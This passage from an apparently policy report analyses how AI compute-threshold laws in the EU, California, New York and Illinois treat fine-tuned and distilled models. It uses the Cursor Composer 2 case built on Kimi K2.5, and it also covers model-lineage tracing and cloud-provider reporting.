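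The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft filed in May, would relieve the original trainer of responsibility for a version that an unaffiliated company creates. The modifier would be responsible if it met the definition of a frontier developer "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The engrossed bill has neither provision. The draft would leave open whether the modifier must count the original training run, and Pinder's case depends on the answer.

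### Distillation and other savings

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four kinds of technique that could let a developer keep a model's capability while staying below a compute threshold. They wrote mainly about the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order, but the figures they propose for the United States also fit the state laws, which use the same threshold as the order.

| Technique | Reported effect | Proposed remedy |
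|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Improves a model with compute that a law may not count | Count it above 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse of a trained model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^25 in the US, and a tenth of that in the EU |
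| More inference compute | Can replace some training compute | Convert it into training compute and add it to the total |

SB 53 and SB 315 already count the compute that the developer itself uses for fine-tuning. The largest remaining gap is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, because even the Commission's broad count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

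The tenfold saving is probably too high for setting a legal line. It rests partly on the fact that some student models are about a tenth of the size of their teachers, which doesn't show that they are equally capable. Other figures come from reinforcement learning, where reusing trained agents cut the work needed to match earlier results by a factor of 10 to 15, but the work needed to surpass them by a factor of only 2 to 5. In the language-model experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A discount based on that result would put the American line for distilled models at 4 × 10^25 instead of 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

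Covering every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold requires no estimate. But the student's developer may not know the teacher's compute. A law would also have to define how much learning from another model counts as distillation, because much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, so almost any new language model has learned something from a frontier model.

This remedy is most useful when one company owns both models. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and release only a smaller student. California's law partly addresses this, because the teacher is a frontier model whether or not anyone outside the company uses it, and a large developer must report the risks of internal use. In the EU, a private model counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. Whether training a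 student is such a process is debatable.

According to Mondaq, New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also counted a model as a frontier model if it was made by "knowledge distillation" from another frontier model, had similar capabilities, and used compute costing more than $5 million. At the rough compute price used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for distilled models was about 28 times lower than the general one.

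New York's distillation clause imposed duties only on large developers, which at that stage meant companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause also required someone to judge whether two models had similar capabilities before anyone knew whether the law applied. It probably didn't survive the 2026 amendments, which brought New York's definitions close to California's, because California's have no distillation clause.

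### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells programming tools, released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

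Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If that is a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25, and the total is 2.3 × 10^25. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists about 32 billion active parameters for Kimi K2.5, and Digital Applied (2026) lists 15.5 trillion training tokens, which may leave out some later training. Those figures yield lower estimates of 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 and, with the same one-quarter share, 1.2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.

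Cursor added about three times the original compute, or nine times what the EU's rule requires. The Commission's narrower count for models without systemic risk might exclude some of Cursor's compute, but Cursor would meet the threshold if about 11% of it counted. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Robinson attributed a quarter of the "pretraining" to the base. If Cursor also did other training, its share of the total would be even larger.

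If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is therefore probably the model's provider. The model may also be presumed to have systemic risk, because the Commission counts the compute used to train the weights a developer starts from, and both totals are above 10^25. Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold on either estimate. The whole calculation relies on outside estimates and one executive's remark. Cursor could argue that a programming model is too specialised to be general-purpose, although programming involves many kinds of task and the base was a general model. It is not public whether Cursor has notified the Commission.

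Composer 2 is far below 10^26 on any of these figures, so Cursor owes no report on it in California, New York or Illinois, and would not owe one under the FRONTIER Act. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would not have applied either, since Kimi K2.5 was too small to be a covered model.

Cursor's next model may exceed the American compute threshold. Cursor has announced a larger model with "10x more total compute", Handy AI reports, and ten times Composer 2's total would be between 1.2 and 2.3 × 10^26. SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in April 2026, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and has since bought it. SpaceX's revenue would make Cursor a large developer in California. It should also be easier to tell who must report, because Cursor is training its new models from scratch.

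### Tracing a model's parents

Outsiders learned which model Composer 2 was built on because somebody noticed a name and the company admitted it. A transparency report might not have included this information, since the items Crowell & Moring list for Illinois don't include the model a developer built on.

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Separate training runs start from different random numbers and end with very different weights, so a close match is strong evidence that one model descends from the other or that they share an ancestor. Heavy further training weakens the match. For a closed model, the investigator can only compare answers, for example by counting how often the same unusual wording appears in both models' answers. That evidence is weaker because models trained on similar data may also agree, and a distilled model can resemble its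 teacher without containing any of its weights.

Error rates that sound low can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a test that compares models' answers detects 90% of derived models and wrongly matches 2% of unrelated pairs. An agency uses it to compare 1,000 models, 50 of which each descend from one of 20 well-known models, with all 20. It would find 45 of the 50 true links and about 400 false ones, so about nine in ten matches would be wrong. The test would be far more useful if the agency applied it only to pairs it already suspected from other evidence. These rates are invented, and no regulator appears to have validated a test of this kind for frontier models.

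No such test can show how much training followed the copying, so none could establish whether a modifier had passed the one-third threshold. Requiring modifiers to name the base model and state the added compute would be cheaper and more informative. This would embarrass some companies commercially, as Cursor's silence suggests, but confidential filing would avoid most of that.

### Reports from cloud providers

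Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could supply some of the missing figures. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. An executive order from President Biden had called for these reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the proposal does not bind cloud providers.

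Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that reporting foreign cloud jobs was meant to prevent anyone from carrying out a frontier training run undetected. He suggests adding anonymised usage reports to auditors. One method would be to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down a customer's training run, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

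For a modified model, a cloud provider's records cover only the added compute, the figure outsiders find hardest to estimate. The European Commission would already have the original figure if the first developer had filed a notice. It could then compare Tarrant's 1.1 × 10^25 operations with Northgate's 3 × 10^25. However, the reporting threshold would have to be much lower than 10^26 for either Tarrant's run or Cursor's to appear in any report. If Tarrant split the work evenly between two cloud providers, each would see 5.5 × 10^24 operations, and the regulator could add them together only if both providers had correctly identified their customer.
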